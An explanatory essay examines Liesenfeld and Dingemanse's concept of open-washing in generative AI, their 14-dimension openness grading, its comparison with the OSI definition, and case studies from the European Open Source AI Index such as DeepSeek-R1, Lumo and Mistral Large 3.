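# Liesenfeld and Dingemanse on measuring open-washing in generative AI

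## What open-washing means when the product is an AI model

Open-washing means claiming credit for a product's openness while withholding the parts outsiders would need to examine or rebuild it. The internet policy scholar Michelle Thorne coined the word in 2009, modelling it on "greenwashing". Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, two language researchers at Radboud University, have since applied it to generative AI. In July 2023 they and Alianda Lopez launched Opening Up ChatGPT, a public leaderboard that ranks AI models by how much their makers have released and documented. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) then surveyed 46 systems whose makers call them open in *Rethinking open source generative AI*. They warned that the EU's AI Act would make the label even more attractive because it treats open-source models more leniently.

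The leaderboard began as a search for alternatives to ChatGPT. Three months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI gave three days' notice before withdrawing access to Codex, a model that many researchers relied on. In *Opening up ChatGPT*, Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse (2023) counted at least 100 research papers that this made harder to reproduce. They found 15 projects that promised to be more open and graded each on 13 features. All 15 were much more open than ChatGPT, but several were less open than they had seemed, and none had a peer-reviewed paper.

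### From source code to weights

For ordinary software, "open source" had a fairly settled meaning. Programmers write source code, which people can read and a computer turns into a working program. If the programmers publish that code under a licence approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which vets such licences, anyone may inspect the program, change it and pass it on. Checking the licence was usually enough to tell whether a program was open source.

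A generative model is built in stages, and no single part is equivalent to source code. The developer writes training code, which prepares the data and runs the training. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the base weights, until the model accurately predicts the text in the base-model data, a huge collection taken mostly from the web. The resulting model can continue a text but is poor at answering requests, so the developer trains it further on instruction-tuning data. This data consists of sample requests with good answers and, often, people's judgements about which of two answers is better. The further training produces a new set of numbers, the tuned weights, which a chatbot runs on. The model also has documentation, from scientific papers to standard summaries of the model and its data, and a licence, which may differ between the code and the weights.

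A developer can release some of these parts and withhold the rest. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), Meta's Llama models come with the code for running them but not the code for training them. Gaps in openness can also carry over from one model to another. Many of the 15 projects in the 2023 survey built on another developer's base model and inherited undocumented data. The Falcon models, for example, drew on Baize, a set of models and data whose makers prohibit commercial use. Liesenfeld and colleagues point out that Falcon's developer nevertheless advertised Falcon as ready for commercial use.

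Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) report that some people consider the "source" of a model to be "the training code", and others "the code and the data". Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, give reasons on each side. Weights encode statistical properties of the training data, so the data plays much the same role as source code, but privacy, licensing and consent can be obstacles to publishing it. The OSI's 2024 definition of open source AI requires detailed information about the data but not the data itself.

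The weights alone are very useful. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own choice of hardware, build it into other services and fine-tune it (train it further on their own data). Licences often allow all this for commercial use without a fee, as *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) notes. Researchers can also see the full probability distribution, the model's estimate for every possible next piece of text, which a chat window does not show. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) includes this access in its definition of an open-weight model. People who have downloaded the weights also cannot lose access the way Codex users did, because the developer cannot switch off their copies.

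Nobody can tell from a model's weights which texts the developer trained it on, whether those texts were under copyright, or what instructions the human raters followed. Nobody can rebuild the model from the weights either. In Radboud University's *'Open-washing' generative AI*, Dingemanse gives the example of a company announcing that its model passed the bar exam. Whether that is impressive depends on what was in the training data.

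### A claim and an omission

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse write that companies that open-wash "collect brownie points for openness" without disclosing critical information about training and tuning. This lets them avoid most of the scientific scrutiny and legal exposure that full openness would bring.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse credit the idea to *Open (For Business)* by Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), a study of how large technology companies use the language of openness. Widder and colleagues noted that some "open" systems offer little more than a download or an API, which is a connection to a model on the company's own servers. They reported that many others wondered whether to call this "openwashing". They themselves thought it difficult to separate legitimate claims from specious ones while "open" had no fixed definition. For examples, they cited the 2023 leaderboard paper, which had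 described the behaviour without using the word "openwashing".

OpenAI withholds nearly everything about ChatGPT, but ChatGPT falls outside the definition because OpenAI does not offer it as open source. An honestly labelled open-weight release also falls outside it, because the developer claims only what it releases. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) follows this practice by using "open" to mean downloadable weights unless stated otherwise, and notes that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) definition asks for. The OSI welcomes open-weight releases but ranks them below open source, as the title of its *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) shows.

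Liesenfeld and Dingemanse do not always use the term this narrowly. In the introduction to the 2024 paper, they apply "open-washing" to releasing weights under an open licence and withholding the rest, whatever the developer calls the result. The website of the European Open Source AI Index, the database that has continued their leaderboard, extends the term further, to companies that claim a legal exemption unintentionally. The narrower sense is easier to defend, since the evidence in the 2024 paper consists mostly of comparisons between companies' marketing language and what they released.

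Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also mention audit-washing, a term from a 2022 report by Ellen Goodman and Julia Tréhu. Audit-washing is when an audit without clear standards gives false assurance that a company complies with the rules. A law that attaches benefits to the words "open source" without clearly defining them could give false assurance in the same way.

### Release by blogpost

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's main example is a style of product launch they call "release by blogpost". A company announces its model on its own website, describes it as open, and adds tables in which the model does well against selected competitors on standard tests. Meta introduced Llama 2 in 2023 as "the next generation of our open source large language model", and used almost the same phrase for Llama 3 in April 2024, after the OSI had stated that Llama 2 was not open source. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argue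 that the tables make the launch look scientific while leaving the company free to pick flattering comparisons, and they call the practice "little more than pseudoscience".

That verdict is stronger than the evidence for it. The announcements show that Meta and others wanted the label, but not that any particular table was selective, and the authors do not analyse one. Meta also published more than a blogpost about Llama 2. It released a long preprint, which was not peer reviewed and which the authors cite themselves. Their better point is that this preprint gives almost no detail about the base model's data. It describes the data only as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources" and adds that none of it comes from Meta's own products or services.

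Liesenfeld and Dingemanse use fair trade coffee to illustrate where open-washing may lead. Fair trade started as a grassroots movement to get farmers and labourers better terms, but within a decade Starbucks and Nestlé had adopted it as a marketing tool. The sociologist Daniel Jaffee, who studied the episode, found that companies co-opt such movements mainly by weakening their standards. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse fear the same for open source if the licence becomes the only test, because a developer could then release the weights under an approved licence, publish nothing else and still get full credit for openness.

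The analogy does not really fit Llama, since Meta wrote its own licence and claimed the label without meeting the existing standard. It fits OpenAI's gpt-oss models of August 2025 more closely. They were released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, so they would pass a test based only on the licence, but *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) classes them as open-weight.

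### The harms the authors allege

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argue that open-washing hurts smaller open projects, research and public understanding of AI. They give each claim a sentence or two and support some better than others.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argue that large companies which get the benefits of open source without doing the work make it harder for smaller, truly open projects to find funding. They cite an article in *Science* on industry's growing influence over AI research, and note from their own survey that some smaller developers have stopped building models and now adapt those of Meta or Mistral. They have no funding figures. It is also unclear whether the label is to blame. Small teams will be tempted to give up their own models when a strong one is free to download, whether Meta calls it "open source" or "open-weight".

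Liesenfeld and Dingemanse argue that open-washing harms research because scientists can no longer count on being able to tinker with a model that its maker advertises as open source. They cite a one-page opinion article in *Nature* from April 2023, some months before Llama 2 came out. The claim is too broad, because weights do permit a lot of tinkering. It is much stronger for research on training data, and their best evidence there comes from image generators. Stable Diffusion's makers trained it on a public dataset, so outside researchers could audit the data, which weights alone would not have allowed. They found pornography, misogynistic material and legal problems.

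Liesenfeld and Dingemanse say that open-washing gives the public objects "designed to impress" without the means to understand them. They report that the mainstream press repeated Meta's claim almost without exception, and quote one headline each from *Wired* and *Fortune* calling Llama 3 open source. This is reasonable evidence that the label spreads, but two headlines don't establish how widely, and the authors did not measure what readers came to believe. Full release might also teach people less than one would hope. Widder and colleagues caution that even with complete code and documentation, people cannot know exactly how a model will perform in a given setting.

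### What users of open weights think

If open-washing misleads people, those who download the models should be among the victims. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied such people on r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for those who run AI models on their own machines. They collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025, and software sorted the posts into 56 topics. The team kept 23 topics, along with some posts that fitted none, and chose the most discussed threads for close reading, 55 on openness and adoption and 79 on how members develop tools together. One researcher coded all the threads. The paper gives two sizes for the final sample, 134 posts with 2,270 comments and 124 posts with 14,813 comments.

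Forum members disagreed about what "open source" means for a model. Some insisted that a model is open source only if others can rebuild it from published code and data. Others also wanted to protect the term but thought open code for running the model was enough. They argued that the old software licences had never required a program's icons or other assets to be open, so weights need not be either. A more pragmatic group cared little about definitions. They argued that hardly anyone can afford to retrain a large model, so the training material has little practical value to them, and one member called it "economically useless". They valued the weights for privacy, offline use and stability, since updates to commercial services had broken members' work without warning. One member had processed eight billion tokens, the word fragments that models read, for $20 of electricity, when the cheapest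 commercial service would have charged $400.

Lee and colleagues conclude that critics should apply the charge of open-washing more precisely. Members of the forum know what is missing from a release, debate it openly and often accept it. The study supports this description of the forum, but is weaker evidence of how common the pragmatic view is. Its tally of coded themes includes 58 instances of "terminological rigor" and 32 of "openness pragmatism". These counts don't measure how many members hold each view, but they give little sign that members have stopped caring about the word "open". A forum for people who run models at home will also attract people who benefit most from weights.

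Liesenfeld and Dingemanse can grant most of this. They object to the claim of openness, which can mislead journalists, officials and buyers even when hobbyists see through it. They treat openness as a matter of degree, so a weights-only release earns some credit on their scale, and they say that open is better than closed in most cases. They also have an answer to the point about retraining, since the researchers who audited the image data only needed to inspect it. Undocumented data is also a business risk for forum members who sell services built on open models, as the case of Falcon and Baize suggests.

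Liesenfeld and Dingemanse have a weaker answer to the point that weights are useful on their own. The 2024 paper calls sharing only the weights "homeopathic openness", meaning openness diluted beyond recognition. But one forum member was using a model in therapy, where patients' words had to stay on a local machine. That use required the weights, and a full account of the training data would not have replaced them.

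## How the authors grade a model's openness

Anyone who accuses a company of open-washing has to establish what the company has released. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse treat openness as composite (it has several parts) and gradient (each part comes in degrees). They compare it to press freedom, which the World Press Freedom Index measures by combining political, legal and cultural factors, rather than to temperature, a single quantity.

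The idea that openness comes in degrees comes partly from a 2023 paper by the AI policy researcher Irene Solaiman on the "gradient" of generative AI release. Solaiman placed whole systems on one scale, from fully closed, through API access and downloadable weights, to fully open, and discussed how developers weigh openness against the risk of misuse. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse instead grade each part of a system separately, so a model can be fully open in one respect and closed in another.

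### The fourteen dimensions

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse grade a model's openness on 14 dimensions, which fall into three groups. Availability covers the code, data and weights. Documentation covers what the developer has written about them. Access and licensing covers how people can get the model and what they may do with it.

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse grade each dimension as open, partial, or closed. Base-model data is closed if outsiders can inspect none of the datasets, partial if they can inspect some, and open if they can inspect all. An API is closed if none exists, partial if it is commercial or restricted, and open if anyone can use it freely. A peer-reviewed paper gets the open grade only if it covers the data, the training, and the tuning.

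The table shows what the 2024 paper required for an open grade, along with the grades of two models whose makers call them open source: BloomZ, from the research collaboration BigScience, and Meta's Llama 2. The grades come from the final version of the authors' leaderboard, which the Index has since replaced.

| Group | Dimension | Requirement for an open grade | BloomZ | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
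| Availability | Code | All source code for data processing and training | Open | Closed |
| | Base-model data | All datasets open to inspection | Open | Closed |
| | Base weights | Weights available, training procedure open to inspection | Open | Partial |
| | Instruction-tuning data | All datasets open to inspection | Open | Closed |
| | Tuned weights | Weights fully open to inspection | Partial | Partial |
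| Documentation | Code documentation | Thorough notes on every component | Open | Closed |
| | Architecture | Full account of the system and its training setup | Open | Partial |
| | Preprint | Archived paper on all parts of the system | Open | Partial |
| | Peer-reviewed paper | Reviewed paper on all parts of the system | Open | Closed |
| | Model card | Full standard summary of the model | Open | Partial |
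| | Data sheet | Full standard summary of the data | Open | Closed |
| Access and licensing | Package | Installable release in a public software repository | Closed | Closed |
| | API | Unrestricted access | Open | Partial |
| | Licence | Approved licences for the whole system | Partial | Closed |

BigScience published the code for training, tuning and running BloomZ, while Meta shared only scripts for running Llama 2. BigScience tuned its model on a public collection of prompts called xP3. Meta used more than a million human comparisons between pairs of answers, which it did not release. BloomZ's peer-reviewed papers include an estimate of the carbon footprint of training its base model, while Llama 2 had no peer-reviewed paper. Meta required people to fill in a form before downloading either set of Llama 2 weights, so both sets are graded as partially open.

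The partial grade for BloomZ's tuned weights is harder to explain, because the 2024 paper describes them as openly available. The authors say Llama 3 is no different from Llama 2 in openness, yet it scored half a point lower on the leaderboard. The news article *Not all ‘open source’ AI models are actually open* (2024) lists Llama 3's preprint as closed, whereas Llama 2's was partial. These discrepancies don't change the contrast between BloomZ and Llama, but a small difference in score may reflect a single judgement or a paper that has not been published yet.

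Image generators usually have no instruction-tuning stage, so the authors replace the two tuning dimensions with watermarking, which marks a picture as machine-made, and prompt moderation, which blocks certain requests. Both grades depend on disclosure, so a developer who clearly states that a model adds no watermark gets the open grade for watermarking.

### Evidence and review

Liesenfeld and Dingemanse searched the web for systems that their makers advertise as open source, then graded each one using only what its provider had published. Anyone can propose a grade, but must support it with evidence, usually a link to official documentation, a preprint or source code. A domain expert reviews the proposal before publication.

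The European Open Source AI Index works in much the same way. Its *Main database of generative AI systems* has one file per system, with space for a grade, a link and an explanatory note on each dimension. Under its *Contribution Guidelines*, contributors must cover every dimension and link their sources, and the maintainers can ask for changes before accepting an entry.

Public links let a company or a critic challenge a specific grade. Because the grades rely on the developer's own material, a developer gets no credit for facts that outsiders have found. But graders can check only whether documentation exists and what it covers, so a false statement about training data could still earn a good grade.

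The review is also less independent than it may sound. A 2025 snapshot of the database's activity lists only three people as submitting changes for review: Dingemanse, Liesenfeld and Dick Blankvoort, a student researcher at the Index. Several others had reported problems or suggested models. The 2024 paper does not report testing whether two people grading the same system independently would agree.

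### From fourteen grades to one number

The openness score is a weighted sum:

S = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w₁₄g₁₄

Here g is the grade on a dimension (1 for open, 0.5 for partial, 0 for closed) and w is that dimension's weight. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse set every weight to 1, so the maximum score is 14. BloomZ scores 12, from eleven open grades and two partial ones. Llama 2 has six partial grades and no open ones, so it scores 3.

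Two very different models can have the same score. Take two invented models, graded on the Index's current criteria. Model A's developer releases the base weights, the tuned weights, a package and an open API. Model B's developer withholds the weights but releases both sets of training data, the training code and its documentation. Both developers put part of their system under an approved licence, and every other criterion is graded closed. Both models score 4.5 out of 14, even though people can run Model A but can't study how it was made, and the reverse is true of Model B.

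Doubling the weight of the two data dimensions raises the maximum to 16. Model A stays at 4.5 and Model B rises to 6.5. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse explicitly allow for such changes, for instance when a user needs to know exactly what is in the training data. They chose equal weights for simplicity and transparency.

They also describe three ways to simplify further, and warn that each loses information. The score already reduces about 4.8 million possible combinations of grades to 29 totals. Bands like those on EU energy labels would reduce the totals to a few letters. If the top band started at 12, BloomZ would get the same letter as a model with 14, and a model with 11.5 would get a lower one. A yes/no label would show only whether a model meets a threshold.

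The most drastic option is to ignore all but one dimension. Almost half of the text generators in the 2024 survey look open if the only test is whether their weights are available, but only a handful do if the test is openness about instruction tuning. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse consider relying on a single criterion one of the most effective methods of open-washing. They call their diagram of these options "both a manual for lobbyists and the means to counter them".

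### Choices behind the criteria

Weighting all 14 dimensions equally is still a choice about what matters. Six dimensions concern documentation and two concern training data, so documentation counts three times as much. A peer-reviewed paper earns the same point as the base model's entire training dataset. A developer who posts a thorough preprint and later gets it through peer review earns two points for much the same content.

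Grading models on whether they have a peer-reviewed paper penalises new models as well as secretive ones. In September 2025 the European Open Source AI Index had an entry for Apertus, a model from Swiss public universities. Its makers had released the training data, the code and the weights from many stages of training. According to the entry, there was no preprint or peer-reviewed paper yet, though it linked to the technical report on the developers' own page. Peer review is useful because independent experts check the developers' account, but its absence in a model's first weeks does not suggest concealment.

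People who work with the models may prefer to weight the criteria differently. In *MusGO*, Kalra and Dingemanse (2025) describe a project that adapted the framework to music generators and surveyed music researchers about it. The researchers considered code, model weights and documentation more essential than an API or a package, so the project separated "essential" features from "desirable" ones. Kalra and Dingemanse also say that the Index team is exploring different weightings for different fields.

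Some of the criteria have changed since 2024. The old test for base weights covered both whether the developer had shared the weights and whether outsiders could inspect the training procedure, so a developer who kept the procedure secret could lose credit under weights as well as under code. The graders do not seem to have applied the test literally. *Not all ‘open source’ AI models are actually open* lists the base weights of Mistral 7B Instruct as open, although the model's data was closed and its code only partly open. The Index's current test is clearer because it covers only whether the weights are available.

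The licence rule has become stricter. In 2024 a system could get the open grade with OSI-approved licences or Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), which forbid certain harmful uses. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse thought RAIL might be better for all but the lowest-risk systems. The Index accepts only OSI-approved licences, which must also cover the data sources and training code. BigScience released BloomZ's code under Apache 2.0 and its weights under RAIL, so BloomZ should have received the open grade under the 2024 rule. Its partial grade fits the Index's rule. Dingemanse (2024) also notes that neither BloomZ nor Llama is fully under an OSI-approved licence.

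The change makes the licence grade a better measure of users' freedom, but licences no longer earn credit in the Index for restrictions meant to prevent harm. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse had seen real differences between restrictive licences. RAIL requires users to state clearly that a text is machine-generated, whereas Meta's Llama 2 licence only forbids them to present it as human work. A user who doesn't mention a text's origin could comply with Meta's licence but not with RAIL.

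The data grades are probably the least precise. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse admit they are "only scraping the surface" of training data. Even the most open developers in their survey described their data instead of sharing it directly, and often said little about how they had filtered it or used it in training.

Sources also differ on the number of dimensions, though 14 is the best-supported figure. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld mentioned 15 features in their post launching the Index in February 2025, but the database instructions and the European Open Source AI Index front page of July 2025 both list 14. The front page combines the API with "meta prompts", the standing instructions that a provider gives a model, so the launch post may have counted them separately. By August 2026 visitors could filter the database by only 12 features, with package and API missing, while a guide on the same site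 still referred to 14. If the Index has also dropped package and API from its scores, the invented models would no longer tie, because A would have 2.5 out of 12 and B would have 4.5.

### A score or a threshold

In October 2024, the OSI instead published a definition that a system either meets or fails. As InfoQ (2024) summarises it, developers must release the model's weights and the complete code for data processing and training. They must also give enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

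The case for a threshold is that people need to know what they may do with a model. In *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the Open Source Initiative credits the value of open-source software to a stable, widely understood set of licences. Programmers can combine code from many sources because they know their rights from the label. They couldn't learn their rights from a score, because a model could in principle get 13 out of 14 under a licence that bans commercial use.

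Liesenfeld and Dingemanse reply that a licence-based definition gives corporate lobbyists a "single pressure point". A company that wants the label has to weaken only one standard, whereas many separate grades are harder to influence and leave a record of what is missing. This criticism fits the licence-centred debate of early 2024, when they were writing, better than it fits the OSI's final definition, which also covers code and data information. A company cannot meet that definition by releasing model weights alone. Companies can also lobby over how much each dimension counts towards a score, and Liesenfeld and Dingemanse predict that they will push for the easiest dimensions to count most. They also accept that regulators may want a cutoff.

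In practice the two approaches agree about many models. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, volunteers who tested the definition passed OLMo, Pythia and Amber, which also do well on the leaderboard, and failed Llama 2. They thought that BLOOM, the BigScience model underlying BloomZ, would probably pass with a different licence. BloomZ loses half a point for its licence in the authors' system, whereas under the OSI's definition a licence can decide whether a model passes.

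Liesenfeld and Dingemanse disagree more deeply with the OSI about data. The OSI does not treat training data as equivalent to source code, because developers often modify a trained model without going back to the original data. It requires developers to share the data they legally can, to say where others can find or buy the rest, and to describe in detail any data that nobody may share, such as patient records. A medical model trained on private records could therefore meet the OSI's definition, but it could not get open grades for data from Liesenfeld and Dingemanse. They agree that some data needs to be examined in private, but do not think this excuses providers of finished products from full disclosure.

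Another option is to use several thresholds. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which Liesenfeld and Dingemanse say shares many of their dimensions, sorts models into three classes. The lowest requires the weights and basic documentation, the middle one adds the code for training and testing, and the highest adds the datasets and a research paper. Each class includes the requirements of the one below, so a developer cannot make up for a missing item by releasing others. The invented Model B, which has no public weights, would not reach even the lowest class. This gives users a clearer minimum than a sum does, but it ignores everything B's developer did release.

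In May 2026 the digital ministers of the G7 countries adopted a similar compromise, which they had prepared with the OSI. Like Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, they called openness a spectrum with multiple elements, but they also set out four named tiers. The top tier is open source AI with open data. Next come open source AI, where a description may replace data that developers cannot share, and then open weights AI. The lowest tier, "weights available AI", is for models whose licences restrict how people may use them. Read literally, this definition puts BloomZ, with 12 points, in the same tier as Llama 2, with 3, because RAIL forbids some uses. The ministers partly guard against this by asking anyone who calls a model open to state which components are available.

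### Whether released parts make a model usable

Neither a score nor a threshold guarantees that people can use or modify a model in practice. Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, distinguish between the properties of a release, the actions it allows and the effects people hope for, such as transparency or autonomy. They place Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's method under properties and the OSI's definition under actions. Properties do not guarantee actions, since a licence may let everyone modify a model while the necessary computing power costs more than most people can afford.

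They borrow from system safety, a branch of engineering that traces accidents to interactions among people, machines and institutions as well as to faulty parts. Their example is a hypothetical language model for a minority dialect. An organisation releases the weights, code, training data and documentation under permissive terms, hoping that local developers and schools will adapt the model. The model would score well on the Index. But the community may lack money or expertise, or face restrictive rules on its digital infrastructure. People may not realise that "open source" means they can download and change the model. The training data may belong to someone else, who could stop releasing new versions. Local institutions may adapt the model once but be unable to maintain it without the original developer.

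The Index covers some of this. It grades a base model's data separately, which shows when a developer has built on undocumented work, and contributors can update entries over time. The full assessment Paris and Rismani want would have to be repeated for every group of users, and they neither propose a measure nor test their lessons on a real release. Their objection still limits what a score can prove. BloomZ's 12 points show that BigScience released a great deal, but not whether anyone outside the project could use it. That evidence has to come from actual use, such as the audits of Stable Diffusion's training data.

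## What the surveys found from 2024 to 2026

For their 2024 paper, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse graded 40 text generators and six image generators whose makers advertised them as open. They added two closed OpenAI systems, ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, for comparison. The most open were OLMo Instruct from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), BloomZ, and AmberChat from the LLM360 project. Their developers had worked hard to share data, code and documentation. Roughly the bottom third of the text generators came with weights and little else, and some were barely more open than ChatGPT.

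The big commercial developers in the survey (Meta, Google, Cohere, Microsoft and Mistral) all ranked low, as did many models built on theirs. Most developers in the bottom half described their training data only in generic terms. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse think they did so to avoid legal scrutiny, which is plausible, but the grades don't record why information is missing. Peer-reviewed papers had almost disappeared. Developers' technical reports mostly covered test results and included little about architecture or data.

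Among the image generators, Stable Diffusion was by far the most open. Some of the others were adaptations of it, and some came with weights only. Image generators often had Responsible AI Licences, while text generators more often had standard open-source licences with no limits on use. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse suggest this difference arose because audits of public image datasets had made developers more aware of possible harm, or because copyright violations are easier to spot in pictures. Both explanations are guesses, since there were only six image systems.

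The authors admit that they checked training data only superficially. Developers often combine and edit several huge datasets, and some train models in stages or on users' conversations, so even a careful description of the data may not show what went into a model. The survey also left out systems that nobody advertised as open, so it cannot show how common openness is in AI generally.

### The rankings in August 2026

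Dingemanse and Liesenfeld's European Open Source AI Index listed 123 text systems on 27 August 2026, about three times as many as the 2024 survey. It also covers image, code, video and audio models. The team described its text models as "ranked by openness" on the index's front page in July 2025, and the 2026 list still runs from well-documented models down to the one they call the least open.

| System | Developer | Place in July 2025 (of 99) | Place in August 2026 (of 123) |
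|---|---|---|---|
| YuLan-Mini | Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence | 2 | 1 |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | Not listed | 2 |
| BloomZ | BigScience | 3 | 3 |
| OLMo | Ai2 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT OSS | OpenAI | Not listed | 61 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 46 | 66 |
| DeepSeek V3, later V3.2 | DeepSeek | 23 | 74 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | 63 | 86 |
| Mistral Large 2, later Large 3 | Mistral AI | 42 | 96 |
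| Qwen | Alibaba | 54 | 118 |

Exact ranks mean little because many systems seem to have the same score. The 12 systems ranked 90th to 101st, which include Mistral Large 3, are in reverse alphabetical order, as one would expect if they were tied. The broad pattern matches that of 2024, with the most open models coming mainly from universities, non-profits and public projects, and the best-known companies' main models in the middle or near the bottom.

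However, some models from large companies rank fairly high. Meta's speech recogniser Omnilingual ASR is 16th and its small language model MobileLLM is 17th, while OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper is 20th. Meta's five Llama entries range from 86th to 117th. A company may disclose much more about a specialised or small model than about its flagship, probably because doing so carries less commercial risk.

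A model can also rank high when its base model is largely undocumented. Ai2's Tülu, a tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1, ranks 33rd, while Llama 3.1 ranks 89th. Ai2 can earn points for documenting its own tuning.

Openness is also separate from how well a model works, so in April 2025 Dingemanse and Liesenfeld's team sorted the models into three performance classes. "Latest" is a small selection of top models, chosen by consulting popular benchmarks. "Full" covers strong general-purpose models that do not lead those benchmarks. "Limited" covers small models built for niche tasks and older models that newer designs have overtaken, such as Google's BERT from 2018.

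The classes do not affect the openness score. They let someone who needs a capable model look for the most open one in that class. The team did not publish cutoffs or name the benchmarks, so outsiders cannot easily check where a model belongs. "Latest" also goes out of date quickly, and the team updates it only periodically.

### DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with R1, a model it promoted as open source and said it had trained at a fraction of its rivals' cost. Blankvoort and Dingemanse (2025) judged it "at best 'open weights'". DeepSeek had published both the base and the tuned weights, and its technical reports described the architecture in detail. It had not released its training data, and the code it released was enough to load and compress the base model but not to train it. The model card did not discuss risks, limitations or known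 biases.

Blankvoort and Dingemanse found R1 slightly more open than Llama, mainly because people could get the weights and use the API more easily, but far less open than OLMo. They placed R1 in the middle of the Index, where it remains.

They also argued that nobody can meaningfully tinker with weights, or assess claims of superior performance, without the data and code. But they note in their own post that researchers can fine-tune DeepSeek's models, and the Index includes one such model, Skywork-OR1, in 15th place. Anyone with suitable hardware can also download R1 and test it. Without the data and code, outsiders cannot reproduce the training to check its cost, or find out whether DeepSeek trained the model on the test questions.

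### Lumo

Proton, a European company known for private email, launched an AI assistant called Lumo in July 2025. It advertised Lumo's code as "fully open source" and said this let anyone verify that the assistant was private and secure. Dingemanse (2025) found no weights, training data, architecture or documentation, and could not tell which models Lumo used. Dingemanse called it the least open "open" assistant the team had added to the Index.

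Proton replied that Lumo "isn't a model" but a service that uses open models, including OLMo, which Dingemanse had praised in the same post. The company pointed to its privacy policy, which listed four models: OLMo 2 32B, two from Mistral, and OpenHands 32B, which is based on Qwen. In an update on 1 September, Dingemanse answered that the only open code the team had found was for Lumo's mobile and web apps. Proton had not published the standing instructions it gave the models or the method for deciding which model handles a question, so users could not know which model they were getting.

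Proton was right that Lumo is a different kind of product from a model, and Dingemanse accepted that Lumo might not be unified enough to belong in the Index. The original statement that nothing about Lumo was open was too strong, since the app code was public. But Proton had claimed that anyone could verify the assistant's privacy and security, and people cannot do that from the app code alone, because Proton's servers choose the model and process the questions.

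Dingemanse also argued that Lumo can be at most as open as the least open model it uses. This rule is reasonable for a service that may send any question to any of its models, but the Index does not apply it elsewhere. If it did, Tülu could not rank above Llama 3.1. Without further documentation from Proton, the team left its assessment unchanged, and Lumo was still last in August 2026.

### Mistral Large 3

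The French company Mistral released Mistral Large 3, a model with 675 billion parameters, on 2 December 2025. The same day, Liesenfeld (2025) welcomed a high-performance European model but accused Mistral of open-washing, because it had released the weights without the training data and blurred the difference between "open-weight" and "open source". Mistral had recently signed an open letter supporting open data as a European value. Liesenfeld argued that Europe needed usable data more than another set of weights, and pointed to Apertus as a better example.

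The post does not quote Mistral calling this model open source, and Dingemanse had written three months earlier that the team had got Mistral to switch to "open weights". Some of the press did call it open source. The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open source AI model* described it as "fully open source under the Apache-2.0 license".

Liesenfeld's main factual claim is well supported. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models separately checks what AI companies disclose, and its *Mistral Transparency Report* gives Mistral a score of zero for explaining how it acquires data. The report quotes Mistral's help page: "We do not communicate on our training datasets."

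Liesenfeld also claims that "true performance evaluation" is impossible without documented data. This claim has the same weakness as the argument about DeepSeek. According to The Decoder, Mistral Large 3 ranked second on LMArena, a public leaderboard, among open-source models without a reasoning mode. This ranking measures performance, even if it cannot show how much of it comes from having seen similar questions in training.

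### How reliable the entries are

Liesenfeld's post about Mistral Large 3 was more accurate than the European Open Source AI Index's entry for the model. In the version of 26 December 2025, the entry gave the release date as February 2025. Its notes on tuning data and code came from pages for Mistral 7B, a much smaller model from 2023, and it gave a partial grade for the preprint based on the 2023 paper about that smaller model.

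By 9 April 2026 the team had rewritten the European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* page. The page now had the right release date and no references to Mistral 7B, and the team recorded there that it had found no preprint or training code. But the link meant to support the model-card grade led to MiniMax-M2.5, a model from a different company.

These mistakes do not change the main conclusion, since both versions record that Mistral disclosed nothing about its base model's data, but they do affect how to interpret Mistral's fall from 42nd to 96th place. Mistral may have documented its new model less well, but the team had also removed credit that Mistral 7B deserved. The April entry also left out the package and API categories, where the December entry had listed evidence in Mistral's favour.

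Other entries have gaps too. In December 2025 the European Open Source AI Index's *GPT OSS* entry had no notes or links for training data, training code or the data sheet. It gave the same download as evidence for both base and tuned weights, without naming a base model. The index's *Qwen-Coder* entry, which covers Alibaba's coding model, records "No base model made available". If the team graded the two models as these notes suggest, OpenAI got credit for base weights and Alibaba did not, although neither entry links to a separate base model.

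A single grade can greatly change a system's rank in the crowded middle of the list. DeepSeek V3.2 was 53rd in the list beneath Liesenfeld's post on 9 April 2026 and 74th on 27 August, although the number of systems had not changed.

The Index's small team usually tries to list the newest version of each model family and grade its largest model, but it has trouble keeping up with a fast-moving field. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, lists its own April 2026 reviews of Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Four months later, the Index still had Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Reported problems took about two months on average to close, according to ecosyste.ms' *main-database* page, which records activity on the project.

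Until more people report mistakes like the MiniMax link, the Index is a good guide to which models are broadly open but a poor one for comparing models ranked close together. A buyer or regulator should check the linked evidence before relying on a particular grade.

### Independent measures

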